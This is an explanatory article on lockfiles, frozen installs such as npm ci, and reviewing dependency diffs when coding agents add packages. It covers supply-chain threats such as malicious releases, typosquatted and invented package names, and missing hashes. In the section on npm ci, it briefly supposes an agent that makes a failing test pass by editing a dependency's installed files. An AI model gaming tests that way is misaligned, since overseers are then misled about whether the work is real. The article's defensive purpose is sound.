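# Lockfile Installs and Dependency Diff Review for Changes Made by Coding Agents

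## Packages, manifests, lockfiles and coding agents

Most software projects rely on code that other people have published on public servers, and a program called a package manager downloads that code when someone builds the project. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands until they finish a programming task, now choose some of this code. Two linked controls apply to those choices. A frozen install uses only the exact versions of third-party code already recorded in a project file called a lockfile, and never looks for newer ones. In dependency diff review, someone reads every change to the lockfile and to the manifest, the shorter list of requested code that the lockfile is based on, before the change becomes part of the project.

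### From manifest to installed files

Suppose a developer is building `ferry-board`, a JavaScript web page that lists departures from a harbour, and wants a package to handle time-zone arithmetic. (The project and all packages in this example are invented.) A package is a unit of third-party code published under a name and a version number. According to npm's documentation for *package.json*, the name and version together form a unique identifier, so `timegrid` 1.4.0 should be the same code for everyone who downloads it. Package managers fetch packages from a server called a registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm's, which shares its name with the command-line program that downloads from it. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that the npm registry held more than 3 million packages in 25 million releases by September 2024.

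The developer declares what she wants in a manifest, which in an npm project is the file `package.json`:

```json
{
  "name": "ferry-board",
  "dependencies": {
    "timegrid": "^1.4.0",
    "signpost": "^2.1.0"
  }
}
```

`timegrid` and `signpost` are direct dependencies of `ferry-board` because the project itself declares them. Their manifests both list a third package, `zonetable`, which holds the world's time zones. `zonetable` is a transitive dependency of `ferry-board` because other packages bring it in, and the developer may never know that the project uses it.

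When she runs `npm install` for the first time, npm reads the manifest, looks up which versions the registry offers, and reads the manifests of those packages in turn. It then chooses a set of versions that satisfies every rule in all the manifests it has read, a step called resolution. npm downloads the archives and unpacks them into a folder named `node_modules`. If one version of `zonetable` suits both packages, npm installs a single copy for them to share. Otherwise, it installs two versions and puts one inside the package that needs it, for that package's own use.

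Three packages is unrealistically few. He et al. note that npm projects commonly have orders of magnitude more transitive dependencies than direct ones. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier count by Zimmermann et al., who found that installing an average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Nobody on the project chose most of those packages by name, so a review of the manifest alone covers only a small part of what gets installed.

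At the end of the install, npm writes the lockfile, `package-lock.json`. It records the exact version of every package in the tree, including transitive ones, and usually the address each came from and an integrity hash, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive. People are not supposed to write the file by hand. The documentation for npm's *package-lock.json* tells projects to commit it, meaning to save it in the repository with the source code. Two of the reasons it gives are that teammates and build servers then install the same tree, which is the basis of the frozen install, and that changes to the tree show up as readable differences between one saved state and the next, which is the basis of diff review.

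If `ferry-board` had no lockfile, each install on a clean machine would be a floating install, which would resolve the manifest afresh and could give a different result whenever somebody published a new version of any of the three packages. With the lockfile, `npm ci` performs a frozen install.

### What a version range accepts

The strings `^1.4.0` and `^2.1.0` in the manifest are version ranges, which accept several versions and depend on a convention for numbering releases. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, the specification that npm recommends to package authors, splits a version into major, minor and patch numbers. A maintainer raises the patch number for a backward-compatible bug fix, the minor number for a backward-compatible new feature, and the major number for a change that may break existing users' code. The contents of a released version must never change, so any correction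 needs a new version number. Versions that start with zero are for early development, when anything may change at any time.

Say a year has passed since the developer's first install, and the registry now offers `timegrid` 1.4.0, 1.4.3, 1.6.2 and 2.0.0. What a fresh resolution picks depends on one character in the manifest, because npm takes the newest version inside the range:

| Entry in the manifest | Versions it accepts | Fresh resolution picks |
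|---|---|---|
| `^1.4.0` | 1.4.0 and later, below 2.0.0 | 1.6.2 |
| `~1.4.0` | 1.4.0 and later, below 1.5.0 | 1.4.3 |
| `1.4.0` | 1.4.0 only | 1.4.0 |

The caret allows any update that does not change the left-most non-zero number, according to Debian's *SEMVER(7)* manual page. In `^1.4.0` that number is the 1, so both minor and patch releases are allowed. In `^0.4.0` it is the 4, so only versions from 0.4.0 up to, but not including, 0.5.0 are allowed. All these ranges exclude pre-release versions, such as 1.7.0-beta.1, unless the range itself names one.

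The range `^1.4.0` allows any release from 1.4.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, though it is easy to misread as 1.4.0 exactly. When a developer or an agent runs `npm install timegrid`, npm normally fetches the release tagged "latest" in the registry, writes a caret range for it into the manifest, and updates the lockfile. npm writes an exact version into the manifest only if somebody asks for one.

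Maintainers use version numbers to promise compatibility, but He and colleagues cite several studies of packages that break this promise. Floating ranges also carry a security risk. A range such as `^1.4.0` delivers a security fix to `ferry-board` as soon as it is released, with no work from the developer. But if an attacker gains the right to publish `timegrid` and releases a malicious version as 1.6.3, the range accepts it just as quickly. The lockfile still records 1.4.0 from a year ago, so a frozen install would avoid the malicious release but would also keep installing any bugs fixed in 1.4.3.

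### Coding agents and pull requests

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, describe a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, the model is Claude, and the harness provides access to files and the command line, along with the rules about what needs permission. The split matters for security because the harness is ordinary software that can run a fixed check before a command and block it if the check fails, whatever the model has proposed.

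Coding agents came into wide use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

The harbour developer asks an agent to add a code to each departure that passengers can scan to buy a ticket. She does not mention packages. The agent could write the drawing code itself, but it picks a package called `qr-sketch`. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways it can declare that choice. It can write the new line into `package.json` directly, with whatever version the model generates, or it can run `npm install qr-sketch`, which looks up the latest release and records it.

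Either way, once npm has installed the package, the agent has changed two files. The manifest has one new line, and the lockfile has a matching edit and two new entries, because `qr-sketch` depends on `pixelpack`, which compiles a small piece of fast image-drawing code for the machine it is installed on. A proposed change's dependency diff is the set of manifest and lockfile lines it adds, removes or alters. Here `pixelpack` appears only in the lockfile part.

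The agent then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that waits for review before being merged into the project's main code. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 2,807 GitHub repositories and found that agents' pull requests routinely add, remove and update packages.

### Three moments at which third-party code enters

The code of `qr-sketch` and `pixelpack` reaches a computer that matters at three different times.

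The first install is the agent's own. It happens while the agent is still working, usually with the developer's permissions and often on her machine, where passwords and access keys may be within reach. Until recently, downloading a package could be enough to run its code. An install script is code in a package that the package manager may run during installation, and `pixelpack` uses one to compile. Such scripts have legitimate uses, but according to GitHub, the company that runs npm, attackers use them to steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for somebody to start the program.

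npm changed its default in July 2026. From version 12, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced, npm no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the project allows them. The block also covers packages that have no script of their own but would trigger an automatic compile, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. To get `pixelpack` to compile, somebody has to approve it with `npm approve-scripts`, and npm writes the approval into `package.json`. A side effect is that permission to run code at install time now shows up in the dependency diff, where a reviewer can object to it.

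The new default only partly blocks this route. An agent that has just added a package normally runs the program to test it, which runs the package's ordinary code. npm's default also doesn't protect other languages. Bagmar and Saraf point out that Python's `pip install` can execute code from a package's `setup.py` file during installation. Sharma and colleagues centre their argument on timing. Update bots, which propose newer versions on a schedule, encounter a bad version only after a developer has pushed it to the repository, whereas an agent writes the version into the manifest and immediately builds on it.

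A malicious dependency can also run during the automated build. In many projects, opening a pull request triggers continuous integration, in which a server fetches the proposed code, installs its packages and runs the tests. This often starts within seconds. Bagmar and Saraf warn that such servers can execute changed dependencies before any human sees the change, though their experiments covered only an agent setting up a freshly copied project, not a build server. A build server is an attractive target because it may hold the credentials with which a project publishes its releases. GitHub describes recent attacks as spreading this way, with attackers using credentials from one compromised project to publish malware through others.

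Finally, the developer merges the pull request, a release build installs the packages again, and `qr-sketch` ships as part of `ferry-board`, to run on the harbour's server or in passengers' browsers. This is the only one of the three moments that always comes after a pre-merge review. A reviewer who rejects `qr-sketch` keeps it out of the product, but by then it has already run on the agent's machine and probably on the build server.

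### Four kinds of bad dependency change

A change to the manifest or lockfile can do harm in four ways:

- A known-vulnerable version: the package is genuine, but this version has an accidental security flaw that somebody has already made public.
- A malicious release of a real package: someone with the power to publish it, often through stolen credentials, puts out a hostile new version under the genuine name.
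- A wrong or invented name: the change brings in a look-alike of the intended package, or a name that a language model made up and an attacker can register.
- An untrusted source: the package comes from a server, a code repository or a web address that the project has no good reason to trust.

People made all of these mistakes before agents did. `tqdm` is a popular Python package for drawing progress bars, and a package called `tdqm`, with two letters swapped, is available on PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelling in more than 960 Python requirements files on GitHub, a rough count that includes copies of the same project. Invented names are more characteristic of language models. Sharma and colleagues give the example of `numpyfast`, which sounds like a faster version of the numerical package NumPy but does not exist.

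Bagmar and Saraf propose three properties of a safe install: the package comes from a trusted registry, its name is the one the developer needs, and the version has no known unpatched vulnerability. Three of the four kinds of bad change each violate one of these properties. A malicious release of a real package violates none of them in its first hours, because the registry is the usual one, the name is right, and nobody has yet noticed the problem and issued an advisory. If `timegrid` 1.6.3 were such a release, its lines in the dependency diff would look like those of a routine update.

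## How floating and locked installs choose versions

Whether a malicious `timegrid` 1.6.3 reaches `ferry-board` depends on how the package manager selects versions during installation. A floating install makes a new selection each time. With a lockfile, the package manager mostly reuses an earlier selection, although several package managers will revise part of it without requesting confirmation if somebody has edited the manifest.

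### Resolution, step by step

Suppose somebody copies `ferry-board` to a clean machine a year after the first install, and the lockfile is missing. Package managers differ in the details, but resolution goes roughly like this:

1. Read the ranges in the project's manifest: `^1.4.0` for `timegrid` and `^2.1.0` for `signpost`.
2. Fetch the list of published versions of each package. The registry has `timegrid` 1.4.0, 1.4.3, 1.6.2 and 2.0.0, and `signpost` 2.1.0 and 2.3.0.
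3. Pick a version of each, normally the newest one inside the range. That gives `timegrid` 1.6.2 and `signpost` 2.3.0.
4. Read the manifests of those two versions. `timegrid` 1.6.2 asks for `zonetable` `^3.0.0`, and `signpost` 2.3.0 asks for `zonetable` `^3.2.0`.
5. Do the same for `zonetable`. Its newest release is 3.4.1, which satisfies both ranges. It has no dependencies of its own, so resolution ends.

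The order in which a resolver takes packages can affect the result. According to *resolver internals*, part of the documentation for the Python package manager uv, uv first takes packages requested by web address, then those with exact versions, then those with looser ranges. Within each group, it takes packages in the order it first encountered them. This makes resolution deterministic only as long as the manifests and registry contents stay the same.

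Package managers differ most in how they handle conflicts. If `signpost` 2.3.0 required `zonetable` `^4.0.0` instead, no single version would suit both packages, so npm would install two. Cargo, Rust's package manager, also allows two copies when the versions are officially incompatible, but not when they fall in the same compatible range. Cargo's *Dependency Resolution* gives the example of one package that requires exactly `log` 0.4.11 and another that requires exactly 0.4.8, which causes an error.

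A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package. If `ferry-board` were a Python project, the resolver would have to go back and try `signpost` 2.1.0, in case that older release accepted `zonetable` 3. This is called backtracking, and Cargo does it too. According to the resolver's documentation, Cargo tries the highest version first, backs up when it gets stuck, and stops at the first combination that works. That combination may include more versions of a package than necessary. If one package asks for `rand` 0.7 and another for anything from 0.6 upwards, Cargo may build two versions of `rand`, even though 0.7.3 would satisfy both.

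Go's built-in tools choose the oldest version that meets every stated minimum, whereas package managers usually prefer new releases. A new release therefore can't enter a Go project until someone raises a requirement.

### The same manifest on Monday and Tuesday

Say the steps above ran on a Monday. That evening the maintainers of `zonetable` publish version 3.5.0, which depends on a new package, `leapfile`. On Tuesday a build server resolves the same manifest, again without a lockfile:

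| Package | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| `timegrid` | 1.6.2 | 1.6.2 |
| `signpost` | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 |
| `zonetable` | 3.4.1 | 3.5.0 |
| `leapfile` | not installed | 1.0.0 |

Nobody has edited `ferry-board`, `timegrid` or `signpost`, but the project has gained a package that its developer has never heard of. She could not have seen the addition in any pull request.

Exact versions in the manifest would not have helped. If she had written `1.6.2` and `2.3.0` without carets, Tuesday's install would still have brought in `zonetable` 3.5.0, because the version ranges in the manifests of `timegrid` and `signpost`, which she doesn't control, allow it. *package-locks*, an older page of npm's documentation, gives a similar example in which package A fixes the version of B, but new versions of C can still be installed because B depends on it. npm has since added an `overrides` field in which a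 project can set the versions of transitive packages. Somebody would have to fill it in for each one and keep it up to date, which is roughly the work a lockfile saves.

The same page lists other reasons one manifest can produce different trees. For instance, different releases of npm have used slightly different algorithms, and some registries (though not npm's public one) let a publisher replace the contents of an existing version.

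A bare `1.4.0` means exactly that version in an npm manifest, but in a Cargo manifest it means the same as `^1.4.0`, so a reviewer used to JavaScript could mistake a Cargo manifest's ranges for exact versions. In a February 2018 case described in research!rsc's *cargo newest*, a manifest listed version 0.4.1 of the package `toml`, and Cargo chose 0.4.5, the newest of the five releases that qualified.

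Version resolution therefore depends on the install date, even though the manifest doesn't include it. npm's `--before` option limits resolution to versions that were available on or before a given date, so Tuesday's build server could install the packages available on Monday. This requires knowing which date to use, and a lockfile removes that need by recording the resolved versions.

### What a plain install does with an existing lockfile

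When `ferry-board` has its lockfile, a plain `npm install` first compares the lockfile with the manifest. If every recorded version still satisfies the manifest's ranges, npm installs the recorded versions, and Tuesday's release of `zonetable` makes no difference. If a recorded version no longer satisfies its range, npm resolves that requirement again and updates the lockfile.

The lockfile still has `timegrid` 1.4.0 from the first install. If a coding agent changes the manifest's range from `^1.4.0` to `^1.6.0`, version 1.4.0 falls outside it, so the next `npm install` fetches 1.6.2 and writes that into the lockfile. If the agent changes the range to `~1.4.0` instead, version 1.4.0 still fits, and npm only updates the lockfile's copy of the range. `npm ci` never updates the lockfile, so it stops with an error if the manifest has the `^1.6.0` edit and the lockfile is still the old one.

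A change to one requirement normally leaves most other packages alone. uv prefers versions already in the lockfile, then works down from the highest available version. Comments in Cargo's source code describe the same policy of locking as many packages as possible to their previous versions. So if a pull request adds one package but moves forty unrelated ones to new versions, somebody has probably run a general update or deleted and regenerated the lockfile.

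A website developer told Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, whose study comes up below, that people who run into trouble usually delete both the `node_modules` folder and the lockfile and then install again. This often clears the error, but it also makes the next install a floating one, which can pick up any newer version that the dependency ranges allow.

Lockfiles also affect whether a project can use a release that its maintainer has withdrawn, or "yanked" in Rust's terminology. When Cargo resolves dependencies, it skips a yanked release unless the project's lockfile already contains it. An existing project can therefore still build, which is convenient if the release only had a bug, but it can also keep using a release that the maintainer withdrew for a security problem.

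### One lockfile entry, field by field

This is the entry for `timegrid` in `ferry-board`'s `package-lock.json`, with the start of the address and most of the hash cut:

```json
"node_modules/timegrid": {
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "resolved": ".../timegrid/-/timegrid-1.4.0.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-k3Vw9T...",
  "dependencies": {
    "zonetable": "^3.0.0"
  }
}
```

The first line gives the folder where npm unpacks the package, and the last part of that path is normally the package's name. If `signpost` needed its own copy of `zonetable`, that copy would have a separate entry, `node_modules/signpost/node_modules/zonetable`. The same name can therefore appear several times in one lockfile with different versions.

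**Version.** This is always one exact version, whatever range led to it.

**Source address.** The `resolved` field shows where npm got the archive. For a package from a code repository instead of a registry, npm records the repository's address and the exact commit. npm treats the address of its public registry as a placeholder for whichever registry the machine is set up to use, so a company with a private mirror can use the same lockfile without editing it.

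**Hash.** The `integrity` field holds the archive's fingerprint, usually computed with the SHA-512 algorithm, which npm compares with the file it downloads.

npm copies the `dependencies` list in a lockfile entry from the package's own manifest, so the list contains version ranges. To find which version of `zonetable` the project uses, a reader has to look past the entry for `timegrid` to the entry for `zonetable` itself, which might be hundreds of lines further down.

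npm adds other fields when they apply. The most useful for security is `hasInstallScript`, which would appear in the entry for `pixelpack`. Others record the licence, the operating systems that the package supports, and how to give its maintainers money.

Cargo's entries are shorter. They have a name, version, source and checksum, and list dependencies by name. If the project contains two versions of the same package, Cargo also lists the exact version it chose, which is more informative than npm's range.

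### How package managers differ

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares early 2025 versions of seven package managers, based on their source code, documentation and trials on sample projects. The table covers six of them. pnpm is an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, Poetry is for Python, and Gradle builds Java projects.

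| Package manager | What the lockfile records | Created by default? | Can a plain install or build rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Versions, hashes, source addresses | Yes | Yes, if it no longer fits the manifest |
| pnpm | Versions, hashes | Yes | Yes, if it no longer fits the manifest |
| Cargo | Versions, hashes, source addresses | Yes | Yes, if it no longer fits the manifest |
| Poetry | Versions, hashes | Yes | No, it stops with an error |
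| Go | Versions in `go.mod`, hashes in `go.sum`; the package's name shows its source | Yes | No, it stops with an error |
| Gradle | Versions only | No | No, it stops with an error |

Go uses `go.mod` as both manifest and lockfile, and developers normally change it through commands. Gradle's lockfile, if a project has one, strictly controls version numbers but contains no hashes for checking the downloaded files.

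The seventh package manager, Pipenv for Python, has the weakest default. Gamage and colleagues report that its plain install ignores the locked versions, takes newer ones if the ranges allow them, and silently rewrites the lockfile. They say the same of Cargo, but Cargo's documentation contradicts them, and the table follows the documentation. According to both the documentation and the current source code, Cargo keeps dependencies at their locked versions after the first build if it can. The most likely explanation is that Gamage and colleagues confused `cargo build`, which compiles the project a developer is working on, with `cargo install`, which fetches a finished program for the developer's own use and ignores lockfiles by default. They list the install action among the parts of Cargo they examined.

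uv was not in the study. It writes a lockfile, `uv.lock`, by default, and its ordinary commands bring that file into line with an edited manifest unless the user adds `--locked`. It is changing quickly: *this week in package management* (2026) reports that version 0.11.16, released in May 2026, can refuse a locked install if a recorded package matches a known-malware record.

Python has had several incompatible lockfile formats, one for almost every package manager. In March 2025 the Python community accepted PEP 751, a standard that defines a common format, `pylock.toml`, so that one tool can install what another has locked. uv can export to that format and install from it, but uses `uv.lock` for its own projects because the standard can't express everything uv needs. For now, reviewers of Python projects still need to know how to read more than one format.

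### How npm arrived at two commands

npm's split between a forgiving `npm install` and a strict `npm ci` is partly an accident of history. Its first locking feature, `npm shrinkwrap`, appeared in 2012. Developers had to run it by hand, and few did. Then, in 2016, Facebook released Yarn, a rival package manager that wrote a lockfile automatically, because it needed thousands of engineers to get the same packages.

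npm followed with `package-lock.json` in 2017. The early versions were unreliable, and two machines could produce different lockfiles from the same manifest, a problem that npm 7 reduced in 2020. `npm ci` arrived in 2018. By then `npm install` was the command in everybody's habits and tutorials, and npm left its behaviour alone. A project that wants the strict version still has to ask for it by name.

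### How many projects commit a lockfile

Gamage and colleagues measured lockfile adoption in 4,859 open-source GitHub projects, all with at least one declared dependency. To exclude toy projects, they required at least 42 stars, 10 contributors and 300 commits. Of these projects, 62.6% had committed a lockfile within six months of creation, and 81.4% had one by March 2025.

The share of projects with a lockfile varies widely around the average. It is 99.7% for Go, 83.8% for Poetry, 70.9% for Cargo and 0.9% for Gradle (three of 323 projects). The study reports 53% for npm and 36% for pnpm as if they were separate groups, but both are shares of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects. Because the study excluded projects with more than one lockfile, the two shares can be added, so about 89% of the JavaScript projects have a lockfile.

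Gamage and colleagues conclude that creating a lockfile by default increases adoption. Gradle is the only one of the seven package managers that doesn't create one by default, so the conclusion rests on comparing Gradle with the other six, whose communities differ from Gradle's in other ways too. The conclusion is still plausible, because Gradle users have to edit the build file and pass a special flag to get a lockfile.

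The study counted committed lockfiles, but a project with a valid `package-lock.json` may still run plain `npm install` on its build server instead of a frozen install. The share of projects that install exactly what they have recorded must therefore be lower than 81.4%, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### What developers value and dislike

The same study includes interviews with 15 developers, nine of whom commit lockfiles. Fourteen were recruited through 59 invitations and one was an acquaintance of the researchers, so the interviews are more useful for learning what developers have experienced than for estimating how common each experience is.

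Six of the nine gave repeatable builds as their main reason. Several also described using the lockfile to find or undo a breakage. One had copied an old entry back into the file by hand to restore a working version. Another relied on the lockfile because GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates and warns about vulnerabilities, reads it to find problems in transitive packages.

The two Rust developers who commit lockfiles check outside contributions by repeating the change on their own machines and seeing whether the package manager produces the same lockfile. Few teams seem to do this. One of the two said he does it in case the contributor has slipped in something malicious.

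Most complaints were about reading lockfiles. All five JavaScript developers found theirs too long, and a Python developer who commits his said, "I don't get a lot of value out of reviewing the diff". None of the Rust or Go developers complained about this. Other complaints were about cryptic error messages and the delay before updates reach a locked project. Developers who read lockfile changes look at names, versions, addresses and the number of new transitive packages. Nobody looks at the hashes, which everyone trusts the package manager to check.

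npm's lockfile gives diff reviewers more information than most, including the source addresses that pnpm and Poetry leave out, but its length discourages people from reading it. Gamage and colleagues recommend that package managers drop the licence and funding details and move the hashes to a separate file, as Go does.

### Why a library's lockfile does not protect its users

Four of the six developers who don't commit lockfiles gave the same reason: they maintain libraries, meaning packages that other projects build on.

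Suppose the maintainers of `timegrid` commit a lockfile that fixes `zonetable` at 3.0.0. When `ferry-board` installs `timegrid`, npm reads the range `^3.0.0` from `timegrid`'s manifest and chooses a version of `zonetable` within it. npm ignores the maintainers' lockfile because it uses only the lockfile of the project at the top of the dependency tree, which here is `ferry-board`.

If every library imposed its own lockfile, `timegrid` might require `zonetable` 3.0.0 while `signpost` required 3.2.0, and the two could never share a copy. Users also wouldn't get a security fix in `zonetable` until the maintainers of both packages published new releases. The drawback of not imposing these lockfiles is that a library's maintainers can't use one to keep a bad transitive release away from their users.

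According to Cargo's manual, installing a finished program with `cargo install` also ignores the program's lockfile unless the `--locked` option is used. Cargo instead works out the versions afresh, possibly choosing releases newer than any the program's author tested. After a dependency broke compatibility in a release that was supposed to preserve it, one developer interviewed by Gamage and colleagues added a note to his project's instructions telling people to use `--locked`.

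npm used to have an exception. A publisher could put an `npm-shrinkwrap.json` file inside a package, and npm would follow it when installing that package's dependencies. npm 12 ended this in July 2026, as the release notes, npm's *12.0.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026), record. A publisher who needs to ship fixed versions must now use `bundleDependencies`, which puts copies of the other packages inside the archive itself.

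Developers disagree about whether a library should commit a lockfile anyway. Opponents argue that it hides problems from the maintainers, whose tests keep passing with last year's versions while new users get this week's and run into breakage. One of the interviewed developers called it a "false sense of security". For years the Cargo team advised against lockfiles for libraries.

The Cargo team changed its advice on committing lockfiles in August 2023. Page (2023), in *Change in Guidance on Committing Lockfiles*, explains that the old advice left maintainers with no record of which versions they were using when a bug appeared, and confused newcomers, whose first contribution could fail its tests because of a faulty dependency release. The team now suggests committing the lockfile as a starting point but leaves the decision to each project. It also recommends testing regularly against the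 latest dependencies, for example in a scheduled job that runs `cargo update` first.

That job answers most of the objection, because maintainers still learn about breakage early, and from a job set up for the purpose instead of a stranger's failed pull request. Gamage and colleagues similarly recommend a lockfile for every project and, for libraries, tests both with and without it. But a test run without the lockfile uses a floating install and will execute code from any matching release published that morning, so it should run on a machine that holds no publishing credentials.

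## What a frozen install checks and where the check fails

A frozen install compares the lockfile with the manifest, then compares each downloaded archive with its recorded hash. It does not examine what the code in a package does.

### `npm ci`, step by step

Suppose `ferry-board`'s build server receives the pull request that adds `qr-sketch` and runs `npm ci`. Debian's *ci.js*, a copy of the command's source code from npm 9.2.0, shows the outline:

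1. npm reads `package-lock.json` and stops with an error if the file is missing.
2. It works out which packages the manifest and lockfile together require, and compares the result with the lockfile alone. If they disagree, npm lists the differences and stops.
3. It empties `node_modules`. This happens only after the comparison succeeds, so a failed check leaves the old packages in place.
4. It downloads the archives listed in the lockfile, or takes them from a local cache.
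5. It computes each archive's hash and compares it with the `integrity` field. A mismatch stops the install.
6. It unpacks the archives and runs whichever of the packages' install scripts the project allows.
7. It runs any install scripts that `ferry-board` itself defines.

Step 2 compares versions. A manifest normally contains no hashes or archive addresses, so npm can't check the lockfile's against it. If somebody replaces the address and hash of `signpost` with those of a different archive on the same registry, step 2 finds nothing wrong, and step 5 succeeds because the archive matches its new hash. A frozen install relies entirely on the lockfile being right, so somebody has to review changes to it.

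`npm install` keeps the existing `node_modules` and can add a single package, whereas `npm ci` installs only whole projects, according to npm's documentation. An agent therefore needs `npm install` to add `qr-sketch`, but can use `npm ci` when it doesn't intend to change dependencies.

Emptying `node_modules` also has a security benefit. Suppose an agent makes a failing test pass by editing one of `signpost`'s files there. `npm install` may leave the edit in place, because npm keeps a hidden record of the last install and checks it against the modification times of the package folders. According to npm's lockfile documentation, an edit deeper inside a package doesn't change those times. `npm ci` removes the edited copy, so the test fails again on the build server.

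### When the manifest and lockfile disagree

If the agent adds `qr-sketch` to `package.json` by hand and never runs an install, the lockfile has no entry for it, and `npm ci` stops at step 2. The fix given in the error message is to run `npm install`, which updates the lockfile. This works well on a developer's machine, where the developer can commit the new lockfile for review. On a build server, it would resolve the package afresh and install a version that no reviewer has seen. A build script that falls back to `npm install` when `npm ci` fails has the same problem, and an agent told to fix a broken build might well add that fallback.

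Some releases of npm 7 and 8 continued installing when the manifest and lockfile disagreed. BellSoft's *CVE-2021-43616*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It records the npm team's objection that this was not a vulnerability, because an attacker would first need to get a changed manifest into the project. That objection is weak for a project that builds every pull request, since anyone who can open one can propose a changed manifest. The source code of npm 9.2.0 includes the check.

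### The equivalent commands

Other package managers offer similar installs under different names:

| Package manager | Frozen install | Details |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` | On by default on build servers if there is a lockfile |
| Yarn 2 and later | `yarn install --immutable` | Stops if the install would change the lockfile |
| pip | `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` | Every package, including transitive ones, needs an exact version and a hash |
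| uv | `uv sync --locked` | Stops if the lockfile is missing or out of date |
| Cargo | `cargo build --locked` | Stops if the lockfile is missing or would change |
| Go | `go build` | By default, refuses to change `go.mod` and checks downloads against `go.sum` |

"Frozen" means different things in different tools. uv's `--frozen` installs from the lockfile without checking that it still fits the manifest, so it is weaker than `--locked`. Cargo's `--frozen` is stricter than `--locked` because it also forbids network access. pip installs what the requirements file lists and has no separate manifest to compare it with.

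pnpm decides whether it is on a build server by looking at the machine's environment, and setting `CI=false` turns that detection off. A coding agent on a developer's laptop will usually get the forgiving behaviour unless it passes the flag. pnpm also has an option, `--ignore-manifest-check`, that skips the comparison with the manifest even in a frozen install. Yarn users can make the strict behaviour permanent by putting `enableImmutableInstalls: true` in a settings file, as GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* recommends.

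### What a matching hash proves

When npm downloads `timegrid` 1.4.0, it computes the archive's SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit number derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the hash in the lockfile. Changing a single byte of the archive changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. A match shows that the archive has the same bytes as the one recorded in the lockfile. This protects `ferry-board` if an attacker takes over a registry or a company mirror and serves a different archive under the same version number.

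Some old lockfiles contain SHA-1 hashes, which npm still accepts. Since 2017, researchers have been able to make pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so these entries are worth replacing.

A matching hash doesn't show that the original bytes were safe. npm normally gets the hash from the registry when it first locks a version, so the lockfile records the hash of whatever the registry served then. If that was a malicious `timegrid` 1.6.3, every later install would fetch the same malware and pass the check.

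A mismatch does not prove an attack either. *this week in package management* reports that programs built with a new version of the Go programming language produce different archive bytes because Go's compression changed. A service that packs archives on request could therefore start serving unchanged files in an archive with a new hash. Go's `go.sum` avoids this problem because its hashes cover the files inside an archive instead of the compressed archive.

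The safe response to a mismatch is to stop and investigate. According to Kochan's *pnpm 11.4*, a plain `pnpm install` used to log the error, query the registry again, and overwrite the hash in the lockfile with the new one. A committed lockfile therefore gave little protection against a compromised registry unless the install was frozen. Since version 11.4, a mismatch stops every install. Somebody who has checked the new archive can accept it with `--update-checksums`, but `--force` no longer bypasses the error.

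### Lockfile entries with no hash

The check also fails if there is no hash to compare. The bug report *npm install removes resolved and integrity properties from package-lock.json* (SymbioticKilla, January 2022) describes how this can happen by accident. If somebody deletes the lockfile but keeps most of `node_modules`, `npm install` may build a new lockfile from the installed packages and leave out their addresses and hashes. Other users were still reporting the problem with npm 10.9.2.

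In October 2024, a contributor to Jaeger UI, the web interface of a well-known tool for tracing requests through software systems, restored missing hashes in its lockfile and blamed this bug. Many people in the discussion fixed theirs by deleting both the lockfile and `node_modules`, which brings the hashes back but requires a floating install. A better fix, which one of them suggests, is to delete `node_modules`, restore an older lockfile that still has its hashes, and run `npm install`, which adds only what has changed since.

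An attacker could also remove a hash from the lockfile. Kochan explains that pnpm used to accept an archive whose lockfile entry had no hash, even in a frozen install, and calculate a new hash from the unchecked file. An attacker who could edit the lockfile in a pull request and controlled the server hosting the archive could have got a tampered package installed without any error. pnpm 11.4 rejects entries without a hash, except for local files and archives from the big code-hosting sites, whose addresses already contain a commit hash.

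### Same packages, same program, trustworthy program

Developers often use "reproducibility" to cover three separate claims about `ferry-board` after a successful `npm ci`: the machine has the same packages as before, it will build the same program, and the program is trustworthy.

A frozen install strongly supports the claim about packages, but two machines with the same lockfile can still end up with different files. Some packages are only for particular operating systems or processors, and npm installs the ones that suit the machine, so the developer's Mac and a Linux build server may get different sets. In Python, a single package version often has a separate archive for each system, and the lockfile contains a hash for each one, so both machines can pass the hash check with different files. Install options can also change what is installed. For example, `npm ci --omit=dev` leaves out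 packages that the project needs only during development.

Two machines can install the same packages and still build different programs. `pixelpack`'s install script uses whichever compiler the machine has, and a new compiler can produce a different result from the same source code. The version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, can also affect a build. `package-lock.json` doesn't pin that version, but pnpm can install a specific one along with the project's packages.

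Some install scripts download more files. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) lists the testing tools Cypress, Playwright and Puppeteer and the desktop framework Electron as packages that download programs this way. The lockfile records the package's hash but not the hash of the file it downloads. Unless the package checks that file itself, the file can change without causing a mismatch.

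Dependencies from git repositories have a similar gap. The recorded commit pins the source code, but if the package has a `prepare` script, npm installs the package's development tools and runs the script to build it. `ferry-board`'s lockfile doesn't control the versions of those tools. To find out whether a project builds the same program each time, somebody has to build it on two machines and compare the results.

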